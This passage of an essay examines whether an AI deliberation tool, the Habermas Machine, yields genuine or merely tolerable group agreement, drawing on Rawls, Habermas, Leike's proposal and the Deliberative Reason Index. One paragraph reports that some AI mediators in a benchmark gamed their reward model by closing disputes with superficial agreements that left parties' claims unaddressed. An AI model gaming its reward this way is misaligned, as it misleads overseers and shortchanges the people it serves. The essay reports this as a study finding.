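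Tessler and colleagues (2024) suggest that some people may have endorsed a statement as the outcome of a fair process, a kind of "settled disagreement", even though it didn't entirely match their view. This is possible, but those people would have been answering a different question from the one they were asked. Most people probably answered the question as asked, since they usually chose the final statement over their own opinion as the best expression of their current view. Anyone who preferred their own opinion and still endorsed the statement may have been accommodating the group, although people can believe a statement and still think they put the point better themselves.

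Asking participants directly what their endorsement means would be easy. *Cyber-human social co-operating system* (2025) describes software that asks participants which policies they could permit as well as which they prefer, then derives a permissible proposal, a compromise proposal and a "sublated" proposal (Hegel's term for overcoming a conflict while keeping something from both sides). If the participants still can't agree, the software changes the options and asks for their preferences again. Members of a Habermas Machine group could likewise tick one of the four meanings next to their rating. A council would then know whether all five members of a group believed the statement or whether one believed it and the other four were tolerating it.

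### Agreement for different reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked how a society could remain stable when its citizens hold incompatible religious and moral views. One possibility is a modus vivendi, which is like a treaty between rival states. Each side keeps to the agreement because breaking it would currently harm its own interests, but would abandon it if it became strong enough. Rawls's example is the toleration between Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe, when each side would have imposed its own faith if it could. In an overlapping consensus, people accept the same political principles as right, each for reasons from their own outlook. They would keep to these principles even if their side became dominant.

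Suppose three members of the voting-age group want votes at 16, two want to keep the age at 18, and all five endorse the trial because neither side expects to do better. Their agreement is a modus vivendi. If two more supporters of votes at 16 joined the group, that side would have good reason to drop the trial and ask for votes at 16 in all elections.

The same text could also rest on an overlapping consensus. One member might support the trial because voting teaches young people about politics, another because 16-year-olds use local services and should have a say in them, and another because governments should test a change before making it permanent. None of these reasons depends on how many people are on each side. Rawls was writing about the basic principles of a political system, so applying his distinction to a single policy stretches it, but it still suggests a useful follow-up question: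 "Would you still endorse this statement if everyone else in the group shared your original view?" A member who answers no has accepted the statement as a compromise for now.

Rawls thought that a modus vivendi could develop into an overlapping consensus as people came to value an arrangement they had first accepted reluctantly. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026), on future disputes over whether AI systems are conscious, similarly suggests that people may discover or construct an overlapping consensus through deliberation. Participants in a fifteen-minute session have very little time to construct a consensus, though they might discover one that already exists.

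In the 1990s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a related kind of agreement, which he called incompletely theorised, where people agree on what to do but not on the theory that justifies it. Two judges can decide a case the same way even if one cares mainly about consequences and the other about rights. Sunstein thinks this is often wise, because people can settle practical questions without defeating one another's deepest convictions. The trial of votes at 16 could easily be an agreement of this sort.

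He also described the reverse, where people agree on an abstract principle but not on what follows from it. The bland text saying that young people deserve to be heard is an example. The scoring guide for *Agora* (2026), a system that uses AI personas to teach people how to find consensus, deals with this by rating quality separately from support. It warns that a statement like "the wage should be fair" may be popular but low-quality, while a detailed proposal with a clear stance may be good but unpopular.

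Agreement on an action can also break down later. Suppose the trial goes ahead and only one in five of the new voters turns out. The member who hoped voting would teach young people about politics may call this a failure. The member who thinks 16-year-olds are entitled to a say won't care how many voted. The cautious member may want another trial. They agreed to hold the trial but not on what would count as success. The statement could have included a test of success, but then fewer members might have endorsed it.

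Neither Rawls's distinction nor Sunstein's deals with ignorance. An overlapping consensus isn't automatically a reflective agreement, because sincere reasons can still be ill-informed.

### Agreement in Habermas's theory

Habermas set a more demanding standard. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises it, a norm is valid if everyone affected could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. Such a discourse includes everyone who has something relevant to contribute and gives them an equal chance to speak. Participants mean what they say, and nothing forces them to agree except the better argument. Habermas distinguishes communicative action, which aims at mutual understanding, from strategic action, which aims only at getting one's way. A member who exaggerates an opinion to pull the draft in one direction is acting strategically.

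In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas also distinguishes a reasoned consensus, in which the same reasons convince everybody, from a compromise, which the parties can accept for different reasons. By this standard, five members who sincerely supported the trial for five unrelated reasons would not have reached a consensus. A single rating of a whole statement can't show whether members reached a consensus or a compromise, because it doesn't separate the conclusion from the reasons given for it. Organisers could find out more by asking members to rate each reason separately.

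*Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) cites John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer for the argument that researchers can't easily distinguish reasoned agreement from submission to the majority, which makes consensus a poor measure of deliberation. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which Niemeyer helped to develop, measures whether people's agreement on policies matches their agreement on the reasons. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank a list of policies. For every pair of participants, researchers then calculate how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are. A group scores well if pairs agree on the policies about as much as they agree on the considerations, so a group that is still divided can get a high score. Five people who back the trial for unrelated reasons would get a lower one, which puts the index closer to Habermas's view than to Sunstein's.

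Scholars disagree about how much Habermas wanted deliberation to end in consensus. *With Habermas against Habermas. Deliberation without Consensus* treats consensus as the aim of his theory and argues that it conflicts with deliberation, because a real consensus would end the continual giving of reasons. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Nicolás Palomo Hernández instead reads Habermas as saying that people who argue must be open to agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to impose their position, but don't have to reach it. He relies on a 2022 article in which Habermas calls consensus "unattainable" and treats political decisions as presumably reasonable but always open to challenge. The disagreement is probably partly due to consensus having a larger role in Habermas's earlier work. The developers' summary, that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal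 conditions, fits that earlier work better.

On either reading, people have to exchange reasons. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the wider tradition of deliberative democracy as basing legitimacy on free, equal and reasoned exchange among people open to changing their views. Members of a Habermas Machine group deal only with the machine, and it is doubtful that this counts as such an exchange. As Monti (2026) argues in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, chatbots are not proper communicative agents in Habermas's sense, because they adapt to what users write without reflecting on their own norms and revising them. A member who writes a critique therefore isn't convincing the machine of anything. The revised text may still convince other members, so some reasons do pass between members, though in the machine's words.

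### Volpe's objection

The philosopher Alessandro Volpe thinks AI can benefit deliberation, but he has doubts about a machine that generates consensus. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) raises problems about the nature of the agreement, moral inclusivity and the kind of rationality built into such a system. He sees these as practical questions about human autonomy as well as theoretical ones. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises his central argument, which is that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's "communicative autonomy". On this view, the possibility of consensus is something people assume when they start to argue, rather than a product to maximise, since there would be little point in giving reasons to someone they could never convince.

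Why people endorse a statement matters even when the result looks the same. Twelve jurors might sign a verdict because the evidence convinced them all, or because a clerk found wording that each of them could tolerate. We could learn much about the evidence from their signatures only in the first case.

The developers' 2026 paper contains an answer, although they first presented it in April 2025 and weren't replying to Volpe. Tessler and colleagues say common ground can take several forms. It may be a statement of shared values ("We believe ABC") or a clarification of a dispute that sets the agenda for the next discussion ("The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y"). It may also be a "meta-consensus", in which people accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, without fully agreeing with its content. The developers add that an AI mediator should support discussion and not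 force opinions into a single perspective.

If the machine produced records of disagreement, Volpe's objection would be much weaker, because members could go on arguing about Y with a clearer idea of what divided them. But the machine would still propose what X and Y were. It might describe the voting-age dispute as one about political education when members thought they were arguing about what makes someone an adult. They could say so in their critiques, which would give them some control, though less than if they had defined the dispute themselves.

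### Palomo Hernández's objection

Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine treats agreement as necessary, not just possible and desirable. He says its design doesn't allow a deliberation to end with the discovery that people hold irreconcilable positions, so a session without an agreement counts as a failure. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* similarly argues that the designers built the system to bring people together and then treated convergence as evidence that deliberation had worked.

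This objection goes a little too far. The procedure always produces a winning statement, but not always agreement, since members can mark the winner "strongly disagree" and the researchers record it. Bakker and colleagues reported that, with the 2022 precursor, fewer than half of the rounds on divisive questions produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. The objection is stronger when applied to what participants receive, which is a statement in the group's name whose text can be the same whether all five members support it or only three. The developers' answer about recording disagreement would fix this only if the system did it routinely.

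Palomo Hernández's other main objection concerns what the participants do. By his count, they act only four times and always alone, writing twice and evaluating the machine's statements twice. He draws on Matteo Pasquinelli's theory that automation imitates the division of labour, in which managers split a process into simple tasks to reduce its cost. Here, people supply opinions and ratings, and the machine relates one person's reasons to another's. He thinks deliberation should give people room to reflect on what their preferences ought to be, whereas the machine takes preferences as given and searches for the text that best satisfies them.

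Mediation by machine removes friction between people, but Henrik Skaug Sætra argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand the values behind a dispute. He accepts that technology might optimise the search for consensus, but not deliberation as a whole.

In their 2026 paper, the developers partly answer this by limiting what the machine does. They leave gathering opinions and managing live discussion to human moderators, other AI systems or a broader process. A human facilitator could also use the machine for first drafts and edit them before the group saw them. The voting-age group might therefore argue face to face for an hour and use the machine only when it needed a text. That would answer most of the objection, though the group would lose some of the candour that comes with privacy. But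 this is only a possible use, and in the published experiments people did little more than Palomo Hernández describes.

He is less convincing when he says that changes of mind can't be explained by an exchange of arguments and must come from a text the machine imposes, because some members' arguments reach the others through the statement. He also grants that many of his criticisms apply to other organised forms of deliberation, and that he examined the published design, not the machine in use.

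### Whether the machine would record a disagreement

The developers' answer to both critics depends on whether their system would produce a text such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". The published statements offer little evidence that it would. The developers describe the statements from the 2024 experiments as being of the "We believe ABC" kind. The statement on compulsory voting that *habermas machine* summarises and the 2022 statement on speed limits both fit this description, since each took a side although the group was split. The 2024 paper points out that a group statement can reflect a wide range of opinions, but a statement can mention the other side's arguments without recording that the group is split.

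The training target, which is how members rank the drafts, doesn't rule out statements that record disagreement, because people on both sides can agree that a text describes their dispute accurately. The voting rule is a bigger obstacle to such statements. Suppose one draft reads: "We agree that schools should teach politics better. Three of us want votes at 16, and two want the age to stay at 18." All five members rate it 6 out of 7, but each rates their own side's text 7 and the other side's text 1.

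| | Total rating | Head-to-head result |
|---|---|---|
| Record of disagreement | 30 | Loses to the majority text by 3 to 2 |
| Majority text | 23 | Beats both of the others by 3 to 2 |
| Minority text | 17 | Loses to both of the others by 3 to 2 |

The Schulze method picks the text the majority prefers, even though everyone would have been nearly satisfied with the one that records the disagreement. Readers most need such a record when a group is divided but has a firm majority, which is also when the method is most likely to reject it. The simplest remedy would be to require every draft to include a sentence on what the group still disagrees about. Members would then choose between different records of the disagreement, rather than between recording it and adopting only the majority's view.

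Rewarding a mediator for agreement can also lead it to stop too early. *ProMediConv* (2026), a test of AI mediators in legal disputes, found that some exploited the reward model by ending the dialogue with a superficial agreement that left some of the parties' claims unaddressed. These mediators looked more efficient because they used fewer turns, but a measure that tracked each party's position separately revealed the problem. The Habermas Machine can't end a session early, but it could also leave claims unaddressed. Organisers could check for this by listing each member's claims and marking which ones the final text addresses.

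Researchers could test the developers' reply with the data already published, by counting how many statements name an unresolved disagreement and checking how members ranked them. If such statements were common and ranked highly, the reply would be true of the existing machine, and otherwise only of one that somebody could build.

### Systems that report disagreement as a result

The best argument for a single agreed statement is that it gives a group a shared position to act on. Low and colleagues chose this format for Habermolt for that reason, whereas Polis shows how people disagree. A council has to decide something, and a map of opinion doesn't settle what that should be. But a text can include both a position and a record of dissent. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* lists several legitimate ways for deliberation to end, including consensus,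 compromise, "acquiescence to difference" and deliberative disagreement, and notes that a group can move from disagreement to agreement in stages. It suggests asking whether the designers of a process foresaw agreement or disagreement, and whether the participants recognise the outcome as legitimate.

*Living constitutions* (2026) works out a format for this. It is about written principles for training a country's own AI models, but the method would suit other group texts. Each provision gets one of three labels, which the voting-age group could use as follows:

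- Settled. Everyone agrees that schools should teach politics better.
- Contested. Members still disagree about the age for general elections. The text gives a main version and one or more minority versions.
- Underdetermined. The group deliberately leaves open which councils should run the trial, for others to decide later.

A provision counts as contested only if people disagree about it in good faith and the disagreement persists after deliberation, follows differences in social position, and isn't due to missing information that more deliberation would supply. A Habermas Machine session can't show that a disagreement meets these conditions, because nobody briefs the members and they have only a few minutes to think. An information phase would therefore make both the agreement and the record of disagreement more trustworthy. *Living constitutions* also warns against having a different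 body draft the minority versions, because those versions would tend to be worse written and the minority could lose the argument as a result. If a constitution keeps only the winning versions, nobody can check later whether some group captured the process.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* would change what the system optimises. Every draft would have to contain at least one minority critique and a "tension" line naming the value conflicts that remain. The system would then choose the draft with the highest value of

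α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the draft represents each cluster of similar opinions, diversity measures how well it represents the minority clusters, and erasure measures how far it leaves out important critiques. The weights α, β, γ and δ add up to 1, and facilitators and participants' representatives would agree limits on them beforehand. Suppose a bland draft scores 0.9 for endorsement, 0.5 for coverage, 0.3 for diversity and 0.6 for erasure, while a franker one scores 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2. With equal weights, the franker draft wins:

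- Bland draft: 0.25 × (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.6) ≈ 0.28
- Franker draft: 0.25 × (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.2) = 0.50

The bland draft would have won on endorsement alone. The weakness of the new measures is that they depend on how closely the draft's wording resembles that of the opinions, so a clause that dismisses a minority's argument may resemble it almost as much as a clause that supports it. Nobody has yet tried the formula on a real group.

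Another option is to label agreements by how the group reached them. *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents hold a structured discussion of a problem. If they don't converge, the system uses a set procedure to reach a decision and attaches a minority report, which shows that the decision came from the procedure and not from real agreement. The paper warns that people who use the decision may ignore the report. That seems likely with group statements too, so it would be safer to put the disagreement in the statement itself.

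Mediators in ordinary disputes have long treated failure to agree as a normal result. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), the parties walked away without a deal in 26 of 55 disputes with an AI mediator (47 per cent) and 29 of 50 with a human one (58 per cent). With so few disputes, the difference could easily be due to chance, but both rates are high, which suggests that many people walk away when they can. A deal therefore means more when the parties could have left without one. Members of a Habermas Machine group can stop taking part, but the procedure gives them no way to declare jointly that they have failed to agree.

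The option to report disagreement is much less informative when AI agents take the place of people. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) allowed for groups of agents to be recorded as "non-converged", but only 3 of 1,244 were. Shao regards excessive convergence as a failure, because human groups can improve on their starting positions and still keep minority views and partial commitments. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) takes the same view of simulated policy debates, where no answer is objectively correct and the aim is to learn which perspectives favour which options. Using a different language model for each perspective substantially reduced artificial consensus in both scenarios it tested. A platform where agents speak for their users might run all the agents on one model, and there would then probably be few disagreements to report, whatever the users thought.

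## Whether the process approximates extrapolated volition

The Habermas Machine aims at endorsement, but similar methods might get closer to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea of what humanity would want if it knew more, thought better and had grown up further together. The most direct plan for this is *A proposal for importing society's values*, which Jan Leike published in March 2023 while working on alignment at OpenAI. Leike presents it as a step towards extrapolated volition using the language models available at the time.

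Chatbots constantly face questions that depend on values, such as whether to tell a racist joke or how to answer someone who asks about abortion. Well-informed people disagree on these questions, and technology companies mostly choose the answers. Leike would prefer the public to decide. But a reasonably representative mini-public (a small, randomly chosen group that studies and debates a question) costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to run, and there are millions of such questions.

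### Leike's proposal

Leike would have people deliberate on some of the questions and train a language model to imitate them on the rest:

1. Collect questions that depend on values, leaving out purely factual or mathematical ones.
2. Record people deliberating. Each participant writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views. An AI assistant prepares a neutral briefing and answers factual questions, and the participants then discuss the issue and look for a compromise or make a decision.
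3. Fine-tune a language model on these recordings so that, given a person's background, it deliberates as that person would.
4. For each new question, run a deliberation among copies of the model with different backgrounds and combine their conclusions. The copies could argue until they reach a compromise, or they could vote.

A ChatGPT user who objected to an answer could press a button to start such a simulated debate, then read it or join in. If the simulated group disagreed with ChatGPT, people could review the case and use it in training. Leike sees simulations as an approximation that takes few resources and suits the many small decisions, but he doesn't want them to replace people in important ones.

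The Habermas Machine does some of this:

| Step in Leike's proposal | What the Habermas Machine does |
|---|---|
| Collect questions about values | Does this, for public policy |
| Record people deliberating with AI help | Collects opinions, rankings and critiques, but participants get no briefing and never talk to one another |
| Train a model to deliberate like each person | Trains a model only to predict how a person would rank drafts |
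| Simulate a deliberation on a new question | Simulates only a vote, using opinions that people have just written on that question |
| Combine the results | Does this with the Schulze method, then asks the members to vote themselves |

Leike cites the 2022 system by Bakker and colleagues as a first step towards his proposal. That system and the Habermas Machine leave out most of the deliberation, which might turn a first reaction into a considered judgement. But they ask the people concerned every time, whereas most of the people whose values Leike's system is supposed to represent would never take part. He accepts that this is a serious weakness, and that nobody could be held responsible for a bad decision.

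Even a perfect version of Leike's system would fall well short of extrapolated volition. He considers a match between the simulated group's decisions and those of a real mini-public the measure of success closest to what matters, so at best the system would be a very cheap deliberative poll. He says extrapolated volition would also require the simulated people to develop their views over time, imitating intellectual and moral progress. He would instead wait for real people to change their minds and then record new deliberations, although this limits moral progress to human speed.

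He has good reason to be cautious. Better-informed simulated people might make better decisions, but education and critical thinking also tend to change people's values. Suppose a simulated opponent of votes at 16 changes sides after the equivalent of a year's reading. The real opponent might come to the same view, or the language model may only have produced a plausible answer. We could find out by asking the real person to do the reading, but the simulation was meant to make that unnecessary. Shao's finding that groups of language-model agents agree too readily is another reason not to trust the simulated change of mind.

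### The conditions one by one

In the table below, a condition counts as partly met if any step of the procedure helps meet it, even weakly, and as absent if no step does. The last column assumes that someone builds Leike's system as he describes it.

| Condition of extrapolated volition | Habermas Machine as tested | Leike's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing more | Absent | Partly met |
| Thinking better | Partly met | Partly met |
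| Being more the people we wish we were | Absent | Absent |
| Having grown up further together | Partly met | Partly met |
| Convergence | Partly met | Partly met |

The process falls far short of extrapolated volition on knowledge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, describes what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew. Members of a Habermas Machine group know only what they knew beforehand and what they learn from the statements. Knowledge is also the easiest condition to improve, since organisers could add an information phase.

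The machine helps members think a little better, because they have to give reasons and, when they write critiques, reconsider the question in light of a text that includes other people's points. Arbital's version of the condition is much more demanding, because people would have to consider all the arguments. A fifteen-minute round leaves time for only a few, and the experiment by Li and colleagues gives little reason to think that several minutes of solitary writing improves people's reasoning.

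No step considers what members would want if they were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose one member opposes votes at 16 mainly because some teenagers were rude to him that morning. He might be embarrassed to realise this and would want to set the incident aside. The machine gives his opinion the same weight either way, and a well-written statement might even give him a more respectable reason for it. Leike's participants describe their backgrounds and convictions, but he doesn't ask them which of these they would like to lose.

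Members influence one another only through the machine's texts, which is a very poor substitute for growing up together. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* argues that stable democratic publics need people to be embedded in continuing relationships, which temporary mini-publics don't provide. On this view, even a long weekend of discussion would not be enough. Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people need to build trust and empathy for an agreement to last and be carried out. Studying a group that met every month for a year would give some evidence on this.

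Convergence is harder to judge because the machine does measure agreement, and some separate groups in the virtual citizens' assembly moved in the same direction. But the people whose agreement it measures have not met the other conditions. It also returns a winning statement however divided they are, whereas Yudkowsky's procedure would leave the options open if people were divided. Arbital suggests that nearly all humans might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips while disagreeing about much else.

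### Whether there is an answer to find

All this assumes that a group would converge on something if the conditions were good enough. Revel and Pénigaud doubt it because they think the collective will is indeterminate, so better methods can't reveal it.

One of their arguments comes from voting theory. Their example has seven voters and three options, and we can apply it to the voting age. Four voters rank keeping the age at 18 first, a trial of votes at 16 in local elections second, and votes at 16 in all elections third. Two rank the trial first, then votes at 16 in all elections, then 18. The last ranks votes at 16 in all elections first, then the trial, then 18.

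| Option | First places | Borda points |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the age at 18 | 4 | 8 |
| Trial in local elections | 2 | 9 |
| Votes at 16 in all elections | 1 | 4 |

From the same seven people's rankings, plurality voting keeps the age at 18, while the Borda count selects the trial. Both rules are defensible. More reflection wouldn't necessarily settle the outcome, because the seven could still hold these rankings after a year of study.

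The best reply is that the group's will is only partly indeterminate. Votes at 16 in all elections comes last under both rules, and six of the seven people prefer the trial to it. A careful organiser could report that the group rejects this option and is undecided between the other two. Revel and Pénigaud similarly say that a group can have "reasonable representations" of its will, which respond to real changes in opinion but remain fallible. They compare these to a compass, which shows a direction without prescribing the route. They also worry that anyone able to claim to represent the people's will perfectly could use that claim to silence opponents.

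### Question order and framing

Revel and Pénigaud also argue that people's preferences depend on how they are asked. For example, public and secret votes can give different results, and it isn't obvious which result reflects people's real preferences. Secrecy protects people from pressure, while voting in public makes them answerable for their choice.

The order of questions can matter a lot too. In a 1948 American survey, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked whether the United States should admit communist reporters from abroad. Just over a third of people said yes when this question came first, but almost three quarters did when it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. Similarly, a group might be more likely to support votes at 16 if it had first been asked whether people who pay tax should have a vote. Habermas Machine groups discussed three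 questions in a session, so an earlier question could have influenced their later answers.

But an order effect often shows that people had not thought of something. The question about American reporters reminded people of fairness between the two countries. Someone who had already considered both questions would have that reason in mind whichever came first. Reflection should therefore remove some of these effects, and researchers can check by randomising the order and wording of questions before and after deliberation. If the differences shrink, the considered judgement is more stable than the first answers. Some differences may remain, because people can reasonably see votes at 16 as a matter of rights or of competence and may never settle which view should take priority.

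### The discursive dilemma

A group can also have inconsistent views even when each member's views are consistent. The philosophers Philip Pettit and Christian List call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose three people agree that 16-year-olds should have the vote only if they know enough to vote (P) and have enough at stake to deserve a vote (Q).

| | P: they know enough | Q: they have enough at stake | P and Q: they should have the vote |
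|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most members accept P and most accept Q, but most reject "P and Q". 16-year-olds get the vote if the group votes on P and Q separately and draws the conclusion, but not if it votes only on the conclusion. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule, majority voting or otherwise, can turn every possible set of consistent individual judgements on such linked claims into a complete and consistent group judgement while treating all members alike and all claims alike.

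This is a problem for group statements that include reasons. Combining the most popular sentences would produce an inconsistent text, in which 16-year-olds know enough and have enough at stake, but should not vote. The Habermas Machine largely avoids this because members vote on whole drafts, so the winner will be consistent if each draft is. But a consistent statement on all three points must contradict the majority view on at least one of them. The voting rule and the available drafts determine which one, and members may not notice.

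Reflection can sometimes remove the dilemma. P is partly a factual claim, so C might accept it after seeing evidence about what 16-year-olds know. The group would then accept P by 3 to 0, and both Q and "P and Q" by 2 to 1, which is consistent. If the evidence instead persuaded A and B to reject P, all three would reject the conclusion. In either case, the inconsistency would have come from missing information. Reflection won't remove it if members have lasting disagreements about values on both claims. For such cases, the group could decide beforehand whether its reasons or its conclusion should take priority, or publish the whole table.

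### Asking which values are wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose a way to look for convergence without averaging opinions. They want to produce a target for training AI models, but their method is also relevant to group statements. They object that averaging values, or choosing the most widely shared ones, ignores how people's values improve as they learn what is important to them. They write that this would mean choosing "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

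Their alternative is a moral graph, a map of values with arrows pointing from less wise values to wiser ones. A value is wiser than another in a given situation if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other one there. It might clarify what was important about the other value, or balance it against something else that matters. The method works like this:

1. Participants choose a difficult request to a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used at the US Capitol.
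2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviews each participant about what the reply should take into account. If someone gives a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asks about choices they have made and what they paid attention to.
3. The system turns the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to when choosing. For the girl's question, one item was whether the reply could help her find people with more life experience.
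4. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another. Participants read three and say whether the person in each became wiser.
5. If most participants who judge a move agree, it becomes an arrow on the graph. PageRank, the method that Google developed for ranking web pages, then gives a high rank to values that people consider wiser than other highly ranked values.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes, about as long as a Habermas Machine group spends on one question. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle (a loop in which each value is wiser than the one before). When participants saw where their value had ended up in the graph, 89 per cent thought the position was fair. About 75 per cent said they had gained respect for the other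 participants.

The small number of cycles is some evidence that people agree about the direction of moral learning, but it's weaker than it seems. The 85 values form 3,570 possible pairs, and 100 arrows cover less than 3 per cent of them, so there were few chances for a cycle to appear. A denser graph might well contain more cycles.

The researchers also found that the method could pick out relevant experience without anyone choosing experts beforehand. Participants who had had or considered an abortion expressed the value "Informed Autonomy" most often. As more people took part, this value rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly under a simple vote count. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one value on one question, and that value appeared in about 13 of 60 conversations (22 per cent).

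A bigger problem is that GPT-4 wrote each story to make the move seem like a gain in wisdom. A good writer could probably make the opposite move sound wise too. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by showing half the participants a story for the opposite move. If most people approved of both directions, the arrows would mainly reflect how the stories were written.

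Even so, the question is closer to extrapolated volition than "do you agree with this statement?". People answering it say which changes in themselves they would welcome, which partly addresses the condition about better selves. A group drafting a statement on the voting age could also ask its members whether someone who moved from one draft's view to another's would have learned something. Members might agree on that even if they still preferred different drafts. But their answers would still be the judgements of present people with little information, so they would show only which changes of view the members thought were wiser.

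### Whether reasons and preferences fit together

The Deliberative Reason Index compares people's agreement on reasons with their agreement on policies, and it does not require convergence. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) used it to study 19 deliberative forums.

The considerations that participants rate, usually 20 to 40 statements, include values as well as beliefs about facts. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* explains the calculation:

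1. For every pair of participants, calculate the correlation c between their answers on the considerations and the correlation p between their policy rankings. Each runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).
2. Plot each pair as a point, with c along the bottom and p up the side. Measure its distance from the diagonal line where the two are equal:

d = |c − p| / √2

3. Average the distances for all pairs that include a given person to get that person's score, then average over everybody. The index is higher when the distances are smaller.

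Suppose two members of the voting-age group largely share the same considerations (c = 0.6) but rank the policies almost independently (p = 0.1). Their distance is 0.35. Two other members disagree about both the considerations and the policies (c = −0.2 and p = −0.3), and their distance is only 0.07. The second pair agree on less, but their distance is smaller because their disagreement about policy is consistent with their different reasons.

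The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums. The most striking case was a citizens' jury in Australia on whether to upgrade or close a road through the Daintree rainforest. Its score rose from −0.07, about what random answers would give, to 0.49. Jurors had agreed on many considerations from the start, but Niemeyer and colleagues think misleading claims from both sides had kept them from seeing what those considerations implied for the road. If so, deliberation uncovered agreement already implicit in the jurors' reasons, which is a good small-scale example of extrapolation.

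In a Swedish study, two groups that deliberated improved, while a control group that only answered the survey twice did not. The group that spent more time preparing its members to work together improved more. Across the forums, this kind of preparation made the biggest difference. Habermas Machine groups never meet, so they don't get this preparation.

The index is useful here because simple conformity tends to lower it. If the two opponents of votes at 16 adopted the majority's policy ranking but kept their own reasons, p would rise but c would not, and the pairs would move away from the diagonal. But people could conform on both, which would raise the index. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that pairs who still disagreed also moved towards the diagonal, and that participants answered in private.

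A high score doesn't show that the reasons are true, though. Five people with the same false beliefs and the same policy preferences would score very high. The score would also rise if members settled on a policy first and then adjusted their reasons to match. And the result depends on the list of considerations, since a reason that researchers leave off can't be counted. The index is best used with a test of what members know.

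The 2024 surveys of Habermas Machine participants can't provide this measure, because they collected positions and not a full set of considerations. Adding it would be fairly easy and would help show whether a group that endorsed a statement had also worked out how its reasons related to its conclusions.

### An experiment to separate the readings

Checking whether people still endorse their statement after a few months would not be enough to establish reflective agreement. A bland text could easily pass, because "any change needs care" gives members nothing to reject however much they learn. A good experiment therefore also has to offer alternatives. It could run as follows:

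1. Groups of five hold an ordinary Habermas Machine session on the voting age. Members also rate considerations, rank policies and take a short test of relevant facts.
2. Researchers randomly choose half the groups for an information phase. Members read a balanced briefing, question experts who disagree, and hear the best case against their own statement. The other groups spend the same time on an unrelated subject.
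3. Three months later, all members repeat the survey. They also rate and rank their own group's statement among rival drafts, without being told which is theirs. The rivals are a firm text for each side, a deliberately bland text, and a text that records the disagreement.
4. Separate groups go through the information phase before they write anything and then produce their own statements. They have no contact with the other groups.

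Each reading of an endorsed statement predicts a different pattern:

| Result | Least objectionable text | Fair compromise | Reflective agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement after the information phase | Falls among those who learned most, or holds because the text commits them to little | Holds while members' own views stay the same | Holds or rises, including among those who learned most |
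| Ranking against rival drafts | Members who have learned more prefer firmer texts, but different ones | Each side prefers its own firm text and puts the compromise second | Most members on both original sides put their statement first |
| Statements from separate informed groups | Similar only in their vague parts | Depend on how many members each side has | Recommend much the same policy whatever the original split |
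| Deliberative Reason Index | Little change | Little change | Probably rises |

The groups without an information phase serve as a control, because people forget and their views drift over time. If endorsement fell equally in groups with and without the phase, time would be the likely cause. If it fell only in groups with the phase, the original agreement probably depended on what members didn't know.

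Researchers should compare the statements from separate groups by the actions each one permits, such as a trial in local elections, because similar wording can hide different policies. They should also include a topic on which information is known to change opinions, such as the disclosure of lobbying. If the briefing has no effect even on that topic, it is probably too weak for the other results to be very informative.

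The experiment wouldn't have to be enormous. Suppose researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in endorsement from 80 to 70 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With independent people, they would need about 290 in each half. Members of the same group influence one another, so if their answers have a correlation of 0.1, the number rises to

290 × (1 + 4 × 0.1) ≈ 406

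or about 82 groups of five. If a quarter of the participants drop out before the follow-up, each half needs around 110 groups at the start. That makes 1,100 people, plus those in the separate informed groups, which is still far fewer than took part in the 2024 experiments. The experts and the follow-up would probably cost more than the drafting.

To limit the influence of whoever writes the briefing, two teams with different views should each write one, and researchers should assign the two versions at random. This would also test Revel and Pénigaud's position. Groups might reach informed and lasting agreements that depended on which balanced briefing they had read. Each group would then have its own reflective agreement, but there would be no single answer they had all been approaching.
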